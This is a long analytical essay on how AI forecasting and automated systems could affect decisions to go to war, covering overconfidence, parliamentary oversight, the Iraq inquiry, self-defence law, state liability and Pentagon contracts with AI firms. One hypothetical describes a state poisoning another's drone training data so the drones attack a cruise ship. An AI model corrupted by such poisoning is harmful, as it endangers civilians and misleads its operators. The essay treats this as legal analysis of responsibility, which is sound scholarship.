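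Leaders can also shift blame without any illusion about machines. After the Iraq war, Tony Blair said that the intelligence assessments had turned out to be wrong, but he was blaming people whom an inquiry could question. If a leader blames a model, an inquiry can question only those who built it, bought it or relied on it, and each of them can blame another. So even if the third premise is false as Erskine states it, AI could still make it easier to avoid responsibility.

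### Predicted permissibility

Erskine's other risk concerns the forecasts that a decision to go to war requires. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether a war is permissible, leaders must predict such things as whether an enemy will attack, whether peaceful measures would work and how much harm the war would do.
2. The evidence usually supports several reasonable answers.
3. An AI system tends to return one answer that looks more certain than it is.
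4. Leaders will treat that answer as settling the question.

She concludes that war will again seem more permissible than it should. At first sight this doesn't follow, because a falsely certain forecast might just as well be that the enemy won't attack or that the war would fail, which would discourage force.

Overconfidence leads to more wars even if a tool exaggerates equally in both directions, because the rules require a government to be confident before it strikes but not before it holds back. Suppose that a government may strike first only if it is at least 90 per cent sure of an attack, and that in a series of crises the evidence justifies estimates of either 40 or 60 per cent. An adviser who reported those estimates accurately would never reach the threshold. An overconfident tool turns 40 per cent into 5 and 60 per cent into 95. Lowering the first estimate changes nothing, because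 the government would have held back anyway, but raising the second allows it to strike first.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because engineers can design tools for which it doesn't hold. A tool could ask several models the same question 20 times and show the leader every answer. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers, and an official who saw this would have trouble treating one answer as settled. Human advisers overclaim too, so Erskine's argument shows that AI makes matters worse only if it is more overconfident than the advisers it replaces, or if leaders believe it more. Researchers could measure both, though not easily with real cabinets.

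Better calibration wouldn't answer Renic's objection, because even an honest probability of success depends on how the staff defined success.

### The double black box and the case for secrecy

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks uses the title phrase to describe a secretive government using software that is itself opaque. She argues that this makes it harder for Congress to tell whether the executive is acting lawfully and competently, and to decide who is at fault when it isn't. Suppose a senator wants to know why the CIA expects an attack. Most of the evidence is classified, so she must first get access to it. Even then, she may learn that the judgement rests partly on a model whose output the official briefing her can't explain.

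Government secrecy and opaque technology each caused problems before they were combined. In 1964 Congress gave Lyndon Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam after the White House wrongly reported an attack on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have granted less authority if more people had known the truth. In her more recent example, which concerns opaque technology, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain non-AI surveillance tools worked and therefore misinformed the court that supervised them.

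Governments have good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew which signs a warning model looks for could hide or fake them. Publishing the score that triggers an alarm would show the enemy how far it could prepare unnoticed. Soldiers may die if a parliamentary debate reveals where and when they will strike. Ministers speak more frankly when they expect their words to stay private. A government that publicly announces an 80 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack may make it harder for the neighbour to back down.

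These are reasons to keep information from an enemy, and therefore from the public for a time. They are weaker reasons to keep it from a small committee with security clearance, although each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. They also weaken once the operation is over and the agency has replaced the model. An enemy gains very little from learning that some software contributed to an assessment, so a government could usually disclose that much at once.

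### What a legislature would need to know

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has more formal power over military operations abroad than the British Parliament or the US Congress. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government normally needs the Bundestag's approval before it sends armed forces on one. The request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later. In an emergency, the government may send forces before seeking approval.

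That list doesn't include how the government reached its view of the threat. A German member of parliament could still ask about AI before voting, when the answer might stop the deployment. British MPs have that chance only if the government offers them a vote, and members of Congress may first hear of an operation from the president's 48-hour report.

Deeks proposes several ways for Congress to learn more. It could regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve secret operations in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If that proved too ambitious, Congress could require reports on the use of such AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, which would matter most if legislators couldn't interpret the reports they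 receive. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of one of her lectures, Deeks regards existing oversight by Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive.

Legislators would need to know which judgements the model contributed to, what question officials asked it, how often it had been wrong on similar questions, and whether other models disagreed. They wouldn't need its code. Most usefully, they could ask whether the case for war would still stand without the model's output, which a minister can answer without understanding neural networks. A government that published the model's source code but not its reasons for war would tell the public very little. Bianca Baggiarini, a researcher at Deakin University, makes a related argument in Erskine's report that technical transparency shouldn't come at the expense of social and political transparency.

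Allies could ask the same questions. Deeks notes that foreign governments can constrain the United States when it needs their help. A government asked to join an American operation could refuse until it knew how much of the threat assessment came from software.

### Iraq in 2003: a thought experiment

Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq is unusually well documented. Gordon Brown announced an inquiry in 2009, and its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, published the report in 2016. The findings in this table come from the inquiry, but the effects of AI are guesses about what would have happened if Tony Blair's government had had today's AI tools.

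| What the inquiry found | Main source of the failure | What AI might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody examined whether Iraq might have no banned weapons | Evidence | Reduced or repeated it |
| Agencies relied on bad sources | Evidence | Partly reduced it |
| Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Evidence and political purpose | Reduced or hidden it |
| Britain invaded before exhausting peaceful options | Political purpose | Hidden it |
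| The government prepared badly for the aftermath despite warnings | Planning and political purpose | Repeated it |

The Joint Intelligence Committee started from the belief that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons. A language model would very likely have listed the possibility that he was bluffing, and had destroyed the weapons but wanted Iran to think he still had them, but only if someone had asked it for, say, ten explanations of his behaviour. A forecasting model trained on a decade of reports that assumed the weapons existed would have produced a high probability that they did, and officials might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

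One of the bad sources was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories and later admitted inventing them. Software that traces claims to their origin could have shown how much of the intelligence depended on him. It might also have brought his German handlers' doubts to more readers, though it couldn't have established that he was lying.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Chilcot inquiry later found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. An AI tool that compares a summary with its sources could have flagged the phrase in seconds, but Blair was making a case to Parliament and could have ignored the flag. If a model had drafted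 the foreword, he could later have blamed the drafting, and the inquiry would have found it harder to tell whether the wording was a deliberate choice or a mistake.

The timing of the Iraq war had little to do with evidence about weapons. In July 2002 Tony Blair wrote to George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." United Nations inspectors had found no stockpiles and had not finished their work when they left Iraq in March 2003, just before the invasion. The Chilcot inquiry concluded that war was not yet a last resort and that Saddam Hussein posed no imminent threat. A better forecast couldn't have removed Blair's commitment to Bush, but a model that gave inspections an 85 per cent chance of failing would have let him present that commitment as a conclusion from data.

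Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody could have known in advance how difficult the aftermath of the invasion would be. The inquiry disagreed, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict and Iranian interference beforehand. A planning tool would have added another warning to those the government already had.

AI would therefore have been most useful in the intelligence assessment, though Britain might have gone to war anyway. A more honest account of the evidence could still have influenced the vote in the Commons, which approved the war by 412 to 149 after hearing Blair's case.

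### Would a state still learn from criticism?

The Chilcot inquiry illustrates what Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis call institutional learning, in which a state examines what it did and changes its procedures so that the lesson no longer depends on who is in office. In 2017 Britain's national security adviser reported to Parliament on changes to how officials share and challenge advice. Such learning doesn't guarantee restraint, but Erskine and Davis think a state can't take in international criticism without it.

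Erskine and Davis argue in Erskine's report that AI embedded throughout government would weaken this capacity in four ways. It would disrupt chains of command and the reviews attached to them. It would obscure steps in the decision. It would make deference to machines part of official procedure, for example if a ministry allowed less time for checking forecasts. And because models are trained on past data, it would tie future plans to past ones. They call the result "institutional atrophy" and fear that if many states suffered it, the rules against war would decay.

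The argument that embedding AI systems prevents states from learning is conceptual, and no study has compared how well states learn before and after adopting such systems. There is some evidence that AI can become hard to remove. The Business Times reported that the Pentagon would need months to replace Claude after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it, but this does not show that embedding AI prevents learning.

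The strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab is closer to a test, although it concerns targeting. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, on the first day of the war. Media reports attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't released its investigation's findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its tools can't learn from their mistakes. This may be what atrophy looks like, but governments delayed embarrassing findings long before they had AI, and the Chilcot inquiry's took seven years.

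The claim that models tie states to the past is only partly convincing, because it fits a forecasting model trained on old crises better than a language model that staff ask to suggest unfamiliar options. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, even argues in Erskine's report that AI could help armed forces learn faster, as long as their leaders tolerate new ideas and measure whether changes work, though his argument is also untested.

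Software might make one part of a review easier. Erskine and Davis acknowledge that officials can document a model's outputs, but they object that nobody can audit how it produced them. An inquiry could get around part of this problem by rerunning the model without a doubtful report, such as Curveball's, to see whether the forecast changed, which it can't do with a cabinet meeting. The test would work only if the government had kept the exact version of the model, the data it used and the questions officials asked.

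## The legal system: advice before the decision and liability after it

A government's lawyers have to advise on a war long before any inquiry can examine it, and they often can't check the facts on which their advice depends. In March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, needed to know whether Iraq had committed further breaches of its duty to disarm, because his argument that an invasion would be lawful depended on such breaches. Tony Blair's office replied that it was the prime minister's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had. The Chilcot inquiry later found it unclear what grounds Blair had for that view. If a model had put the chance of a hidden weapons programme at 90 per cent, Blair's office could have cited that figure, but Goldsmith would still have had no way to check it.

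### The tests for self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threatening or using force. Article 51 preserves the right of states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council takes the measures needed to restore peace. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) explains how courts and scholars have interpreted this right.

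In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only a use of force serious in its scale and effects is an armed attack. A minor border incident can therefore be illegal without giving the other side a right to fight back. The United States disagrees and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Lawyers also dispute whether a state may strike before it is attacked. Many scholars accept this if the attack is imminent, but others point out that the Charter mentions only an attack that "occurs". The classic formula comes from an 1841 letter in which Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini thinks that if the law permits such strikes at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.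 He finds no legal basis for a strike to prevent an attack that is merely possible. Some governments and lawyers prefer a looser test, which lets a state strike at its last good chance to defend itself.

Force must also be necessary, meaning that the victim has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation or sanctions. Its government needn't first try alternatives that it can reasonably expect to fail.

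Finally, the response must be proportionate. A minority of scholars compare the damage it does with that of the original attack. Most, including Roscini, compare it with the purpose of stopping the attack, so a state may sometimes use more force than its attacker did. The size of the response still counts as evidence of its purpose. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody.

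### One border crisis, four questions

Suppose the army across the disputed border has moved three brigades to the border town, and a model gives an 80 per cent chance of an attack within a month if the government does nothing.

| Legal question | What AI can contribute | What needs a legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Has an armed attack occurred? | Detecting shellfire, locating the guns, estimating damage | Whether the shelling is serious enough, and whether the neighbouring state is responsible for it |
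| Is an attack imminent? | A probability and a likely date | Whether the law allows a first strike at all, and how close and certain the attack must be |
| Is force necessary? | The chance that each peaceful measure would work | Which alternatives a reasonable government must accept, and at what risk |
| Is the response proportionate? | Expected damage, casualties and military effect | Which aims count as defence, and how much harm they justify |

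The 80 per cent figure is not enough to answer any of these questions. It could include only a 5 per cent chance of an attack in the next two days, in which case a mediator would still have time to arrive and a strike today would fail Roscini's test of imminence.

The 80 per cent figure is also the wrong one for judging necessity. Suppose that reinforcing the town and accepting mediation would reduce the chance of an attack to 25 per cent. A planning tool that compares a strike with doing nothing would still show the strike averting an 80 per cent risk. The lawyers have to compare the strike with the best peaceful alternative, which leaves a 25 per cent risk. They must then decide whether a state has to live with that risk, and no treaty specifies what percentage would justify force.

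A planning tool may rank an option highly because of an effect that makes it disproportionate and therefore illegal. A strike on the neighbour's fuel depots might stop the three brigades, which is a defensive aim, but it might also weaken the neighbour for five years. A commander would welcome that, but self-defence doesn't cover it. Distance can also be evidence that a response has gone beyond defence. Uganda claimed it had acted in self-defence when it seized airports and towns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, many hundreds of kilometres from its border, but in 2005 the International Court of Justice found the seizures neither necessary nor proportionate.

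Roscini sees some uses for AI in these assessments. He notes that some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and suggests that a similar system could predict whether a state will repeat an attack. Such a prediction matters because a state may lawfully respond to an attack that has already stopped if that attack was part of a continuing campaign. But there are few past wars to train such a system on, and even fewer in which a state attacked a neighbour, paused and then chose whether to attack again.

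He doubts that programmers could turn reasonableness into code, partly because, he says, AI systems can't understand what concepts mean. He cites a 2019 Red Cross paper for this claim, but it poorly describes current language models, which can discuss proportionality at length and apply it to new facts. A better reason for doubt is that testers would have few agreed answers to check a model against. International courts have decided only a handful of self-defence cases, and scholars still argue about those.

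### AI in the legal adviser's office

There seems to be no public record of government lawyers using AI to advise on whether to start a war, although governments keep most such advice secret. In an early article on the subject, *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) saw promise in machine learning's ability to predict outcomes and compare risks. But they warned against trying to reduce "contested and malleable concepts" to binary decision trees (quoted in Roscini).

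Lawyers' mistakes with AI are better documented in ordinary courts, where judges have penalised some lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented. A legal adviser can catch invented cases by looking them up, but a slanted selection of real cases is harder to notice. Customary international law comes from what states do and what they accept as law, and some governments publish far more of their legal opinions in English than others. A model trained mostly on English text might therefore present the American view of what counts as an armed attack as more widely shared than it is.

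Goldsmith's advice shows how much legal advice can depend on the question asked. On 7 March 2003 he told Blair that a reasonable case could be made for relying on existing Security Council resolutions, but that a new one would be the safest course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions authorised force, and he left out his doubts. A language model could draft either text in a minute, depending on whether the user asked for an assessment or for the strongest case.

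### When an automated system starts a war by mistake

When self-defence is automated, no one can consult a lawyer at the moment of attack, so the government has to settle the legal questions when it designs and deploys the system. Roscini adds that such a system would need a way to demand that the attacker stop, unless this was clearly pointless. People would also need to be able to halt the system if the Security Council took effective action.

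Ashley Deeks has analysed three hypothetical cases in which automated self-defence goes wrong. In Erskine's policy report, she concludes that the resulting use of force will probably be illegal unless the state made an "honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or can rely on one of the general excuses in the law of state responsibility. She describes this area of law as nascent, and the exception for mistakes is controversial.

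Support for excusing a state that mistakenly believed it was under attack comes mainly from the Vincennes case. After the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other states, including Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whom Deeks follows closely, tentatively accepts a limited excuse for reactions made with no time to deliberate.

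The contrary view is that the law on force contains no such excuse, because Article 51 gives a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and a state that only believes it is under attack does not meet that condition, however careful it was. Katie Johnston supports part of this position in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention, so a strike can qualify even if the person or machine that launched it was mistaken. She also thinks modifying the law on force to deal with AI would be inappropriate. In the same volume, Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines whether responsibility under Article 2(4) is subjective or objective.

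Johnston's claim creates a difficulty for anyone who accepts the excuse. If State A sinks State B's ships by a reasonable mistake, A has acted lawfully, but B has still suffered an armed attack and may have a right to defend itself, so both could be fighting legally. The strict view avoids this problem and fits the wording of Article 51 better, but it would put a state that acted carefully on convincing evidence in breach of the Charter. Support for the excuse is rather thin because it comes from what governments said about a single incident, but the states that made those statements include three of the Security Council's five permanent members.

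#### The flawed system

In Deeks's first case, State A deploys armed underwater drones that launch missiles at the source of any attack or imminent threat. The drones have passed the navy's standard tests. Two of State B's warships cross A's territorial waters peacefully, as the law of the sea allows. The drones mistake their passage for the start of an attack and sink both ships.

On the strict view, A has broken the law. If the law excuses reasonable mistakes, whether A broke it depends on how A built and tested the drones, and Deeks would make A prove that it took enough care. Even if A proved this, it might owe compensation, though lawyers disagree about that. Deeks also argues that a reasonable state would go beyond the standard tests by demanding a very high level of confidence, hiring friendly hackers to attack the system and trying it against a rival AI system. She thinks such checks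 should have revealed the fault, so A would probably fail this tougher standard.

A test score alone can't show that a system is safe enough. If the drones correctly recognise harmless ships 99.9 per cent of the time and meet 2,000 a year, they will attack about two a year on average. A navy that used them only during a declared emergency, when they might meet 20 harmless ships, would run about a 2 per cent risk of attacking one. So a judge would need to know both how well the drones made the decision and how often A expected them to make it.

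Milanovic's reason for excusing mistakes also fits this case poorly, because the people who chose the drones' rules had years to decide, rather than the minutes that the captain of the Vincennes had.

Deeks presumes that the same analysis would apply if the error came from a decision-support system. But ministers who order the strike themselves might find it harder to claim a reasonable mistake, because they could have asked for other evidence before acting.

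#### The poisoned system

In the second case, State B corrupts the data State A uses to train its drones. The drones then mistake a cruise ship from State C carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre in State C's territory.

If B corrupted the data before A tested the drones, Deeks thinks A is probably responsible, assuming reasonable security would have kept B out and reasonable tests would have revealed the damage. If B hacked the drones after the tests, A has a better defence, because it could argue that it took proper care or that the attack was *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. A state can't use this excuse if it helped cause the event or accepted the risk of it. Some lawyers would say that anyone who deploys armed drones accepts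 the risk of hacking.

State C may now want to retaliate against A. If A immediately explains what happened and shares the forensic evidence, C should conclude that force is unnecessary, because no further attack is coming. State A might hesitate to hand over details of a secret weapon during a crisis, but without them C would have little reason to believe its explanation.

State B fired no weapons, so its responsibility depends on causation. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) explains that lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without B's conduct, and separately whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to blame B. Deeks thinks few would call the poisoning itself a use of force. The argument that B caused an illegal use of force against C is stronger if B could foresee that the drones might fire.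 B would find it hard to deny such foresight in her scenario, because it knows the drones may launch missiles at harmless objects. Without that foresight, B would have committed the lesser wrong of interfering in A's affairs.

#### Two competing systems

The third case involves two fleets of underwater drones whose makers never tested them against each other. State A's drones approach State B's just outside A's territorial waters and use sonar to gather information. B's drones jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. A's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack and sink A's drones with missiles.

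Neither country programmed its drones to do anything plainly illegal. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, warning shots are not a use of force. Still, Deeks doubts that it was reasonable for A to make jamming the trigger, since jamming isn't very threatening, or to send no milder warning first. B's drones were in international waters, and B may have had grounds to treat the shots as hostile. But no human life was at risk on either side, so it is less clear that missiles were a lawful response.

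Both states might plead *force majeure*, but Deeks thinks the better view is that both were at fault, because a clash that might have been rare and unforeseeable in 2015 is now easy to foresee. That seems right about carelessness, but it leaves out a difference between the two states. If warning shots are not force, B's missiles were the first use of force in the encounter. On the strict view, B would then be the one that broke the law, even though A's badly chosen trigger turned a dispute over sonar into shooting.

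### What the state owes and whom a court can convict

The three cases concern state responsibility rather than criminal liability. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders, and it can be held responsible without a programmer or officer first being found guilty. The state must stop the wrongful conduct, give guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and repair the harm.

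Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state's responsibility can begin before it uses a system, if it fails to ensure that the AI it develops or buys complies with the state's obligations. Guarantees against repetition are particularly valuable here, because every copy of a faulty system may contain the same fault. Enforcement is weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States refused to comply with the court's 1986 ruling in favor of Nicaragua.

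Boutin stresses that state and individual responsibility can apply at the same time. The individual crime that corresponds to an illegal war is aggression, for which the International Criminal Court has never tried anyone. The court can try people for aggression only if they effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, which excludes almost everyone who builds an AI system or fits it into a ministry. The use of force must also be a manifest violation of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale, which probably excludes an isolated accident such as the sinking in Deeks's first case. The court can't try nationals of non-member countries for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation, and the United States, Russia and China are not members.

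A false forecast could protect a leader even where it didn't protect the state. Under the court's statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A president who sincerely believed a model's warning of an attack might be innocent of aggression, even if that belief was careless. The state would still be responsible, because a careless mistake isn't a reasonable one. The president's defence would be much weaker if staff had said the model was unreliable, or if someone had adjusted it until it produced the desired warning.

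Most legal writing about individuals and military AI deals with crimes committed during a war, as does *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2025). The title of Jonathan Kwik's article on autonomous weapons in *International Law Studies* refers to a related problem, criminal liability for "not knowing the knowable". If ignorance is a defence, leaders have a reason not to ask how well a model works.

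### Proving what happened without the records

A court cannot judge whether a mistake was honest and reasonable without knowing what officials knew, but the government may have kept no useful records or may refuse to release them. In 2025 Sarah Logan proposed borrowing from how international criminal courts handle evidence. She argues, in a paper summarised in the Australian National University's *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, that a court can hold people to account without complete certainty or the paperwork a ministry would normally produce.

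Logan studied the tribunal that the UN set up in 1993 for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its judges had to assess technologies they didn't fully understand, and she draws three lessons from their approach. The first is corroboration. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, forensic evidence from mass graves supported survivors' accounts of the executions. The second is contestability. In the Popović case, defence experts challenged the prosecution's DNA analysis, and the judges found the analysis more convincing because the challenge failed.

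The third lesson is about authenticity, meaning where evidence comes from. The United States supplied aerial images of disturbed earth at suspected graves but refused to let anyone discuss in court how it had obtained them. The judges accepted the images anyway because they trusted the source. By contrast, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon rejected documents from WikiLeaks that it couldn't verify.

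In the border crisis, this would mean comparing the model's warning with evidence gathered in other ways, letting opposing experts test the model, and establishing that the output before the court is the one ministers saw. None of these steps requires anyone to explain the model's inner workings.

Corroboration and contestability would also work well for a model's forecast. A court could ask other experts to run the same kind of model on the evidence available at the time, and could compare the forecast with what the neighbour's soldiers later said about their orders. Authenticity would be harder to establish. In the Yugoslav cases the United States was vouching for images in somebody else's trial, but a government accused of starting an illegal war would be vouching for its own evidence, so a court would have much less reason to trust it. Logan's method could help establish how a decision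 was made, but after a first strike it still couldn't show whether the predicted attack would have come.

### Does the duty to review weapons cover advice?

Reviewing the legality of an AI system before a war would be better than holding a trial afterwards, and international law may already require such a review. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Müller and colleagues suggest that this rule arguably covers AI systems that support decisions to use force.

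The wording gives them some support. "Means or method" is broader than "weapon", and the review must consider any rule of international law that binds the state, which would include the Charter. A system that selects targets helps determine how a state fights, so the case for reviewing it is fairly strong. Deeks's armed drones clearly qualify because they are weapons.

The case against applying the article to a forecasting model is stronger. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and advice about whether to fight comes before any fighting. The Protocol regulates conduct in armed conflict, while the Charter governs whether starting one is legal. If a model that informs a cabinet counted as a means of warfare, it would be hard to exclude an ambassador's cable or an economist's spreadsheet.

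The rule would also be hard to apply. A reviewer can determine in advance that a poison gas is illegal in all circumstances, but whether a strike is legal self-defence depends on the facts of a particular crisis. Müller and colleagues partly concede this, saying that nobody can conclusively answer the question for systems whose operation can't be fully predicted. The rule also wouldn't cover the United States, Israel or India, which have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

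Article 36 probably doesn't require a government to review a forecasting model for narrower faults, such as a definition of "attack" that includes minor border incidents or a ranking that rewards lasting damage to the neighbour. A voluntary review for these faults would still be useful.

### What international rules leave out

Since 2023 governments have agreed several texts on military AI. Leaving aside their commitments on nuclear weapons, the main ones are these:

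| Text | Scope | Supporters | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Military AI in general, including legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch systems off | 57 states by October 2024, led by the United States | Not binding |
| Call to Action, summit in The Hague, 2023 | General principles for responsible military AI | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Not binding |
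| Blueprint for Action, summit in Seoul, 2024 | More detailed principles on law, human control and risk | About 60 states, without China | Not binding |
| Pathways to Action, summit in A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Steps for putting the earlier principles into practice | 35 of some 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | Military AI and international security, mainly beyond autonomous weapons | 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions; Russia and North Korea opposed it | A recommendation, though it refers to binding law |
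| Follow-up General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Continued the process with informal talks in Geneva in 2026 | A large majority | A recommendation |

The Political Declaration is the most specific about how armed forces should build and use AI. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), which puts the number of endorsing states at 57, describes the declaration's obligations as "soft". The declaration's measures could improve a warning model, because a state that followed them would test the model and train its users. But the legal measure emphasises humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. The declaration sets no conditions for relying on AI when deciding whether to fight.

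Support at the summits has become fragile, even for non-binding texts. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text, which required little of them, but neither endorsed the third's. Their choices about military AI matter more to other countries than anyone else's.

Resolution 79/239 comes closest to addressing the resort to force. As Roscini notes, the General Assembly recalled in the resolution that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The Charter's prohibition on force therefore covers a war started on the basis of a model's forecast, as it would have without the resolution. The resolution doesn't specify how sure a state must be before it acts on such a forecast, or whether a machine's error excuses the state. Erskine and Miller describe a "conspicuous blind spot" in discussions of international regulation,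 which mostly concern the conduct of war rather than the decision to start one.

The resolution also asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and Erskine submitted her project's recommendations in response. One from Deeks, which could take effect without a treaty, is that Australia's defence department and its closest intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) consider stating publicly what standard of care they think the law requires. Experts are drafting the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, but it can't bind governments, whereas a government's own statement can later be quoted against it. If several states declared that a state relying on AI for self-defence must prove it took reasonable care, a state attacked by mistake would know what explanation to demand before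 deciding whether to retaliate.

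## The economic system: firms, contracts and dependence on suppliers

Private firms build most of the software and know how they trained it, so a state that had to prove it used a model's forecast with reasonable care would need help from those firms.

### From the chip to the ministry

Suppose the warning model for the disputed border runs inside a commercial product. Several firms then stand between the raw data and the minister, and each can change what the minister reads.

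| Layer | American examples | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Nvidia, Amazon Web Services | How much computing power customers get, and at what price |
| Model | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok | Training data, refusals, new versions, terms of use |
| Data platform | Palantir's Maven Smart System | Which sources and models feed the display, and what users see first |
| Defence contractor | Scale AI, Anduril | Standing instructions to the model, default alarm thresholds and weights |
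| Ministry | Defence department, intelligence service | The question, who sees the answer, and which suppliers to hire |

A user who typed a request can fairly easily tell when a model refuses it, but a refusal inside a planning tool is harder to spot. If the developer has trained the model to decline requests about attacking infrastructure, the tool may simply produce a list of possible strikes that leaves out the one on the fuel depots.

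An update can also go unnoticed. The warning system in the earlier example raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks, and about 8.7 per cent of its alarms were real. Suppose a new version of the model scores the same data slightly higher, raising the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent. Only about 3.1 per cent of alarms will then be real, although the screen will look the same.

Companies that build AI models also have suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 on computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, formerly xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Starting in early 2027, either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. The models that the Pentagon now uses in place of Anthropic's Claude include Grok, the rival model from Elon Musk's companies.

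### How the firms rewrote their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. It then dropped that prohibition but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, as Erskine and Miller recount. In December 2024 it partnered with Anduril, initially to improve air defences.

Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Meta's published rules for its Llama models still prohibit military uses, but since November 2024 the company has let defence contractors adapt Llama under separate, looser rules.

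Anthropic loosened its terms for government customers one use at a time. By January 2026, the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

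OpenAI has since published limits that look much the same. In a July 2026 statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions".

The old bans on all military use would have covered advice on whether to start a war, but the narrower ones mostly don't. A ban on autonomous weapons could stop a navy from using a model in the armed drones that Ashley Deeks imagines, but an analyst could still ask the same model whether a neighbouring country will attack. OpenAI's third limit, on automated decisions, comes closest to covering such advice, but a forecast that a minister reads before deciding is hardly an automated decision.

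### Contracts and GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone used the models.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and had added ChatGPT and Grok by the end of August 2026. A warning of attack would normally be written up on classified systems such as Maven, which get their models through separate arrangements.

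In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), anonymous officials disagreed about how much GenAI.mil helps. One refuses to look at any work that their team hasn't run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or work inside an inbox.

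### The dispute over Claude

Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025 and led to the dispute. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

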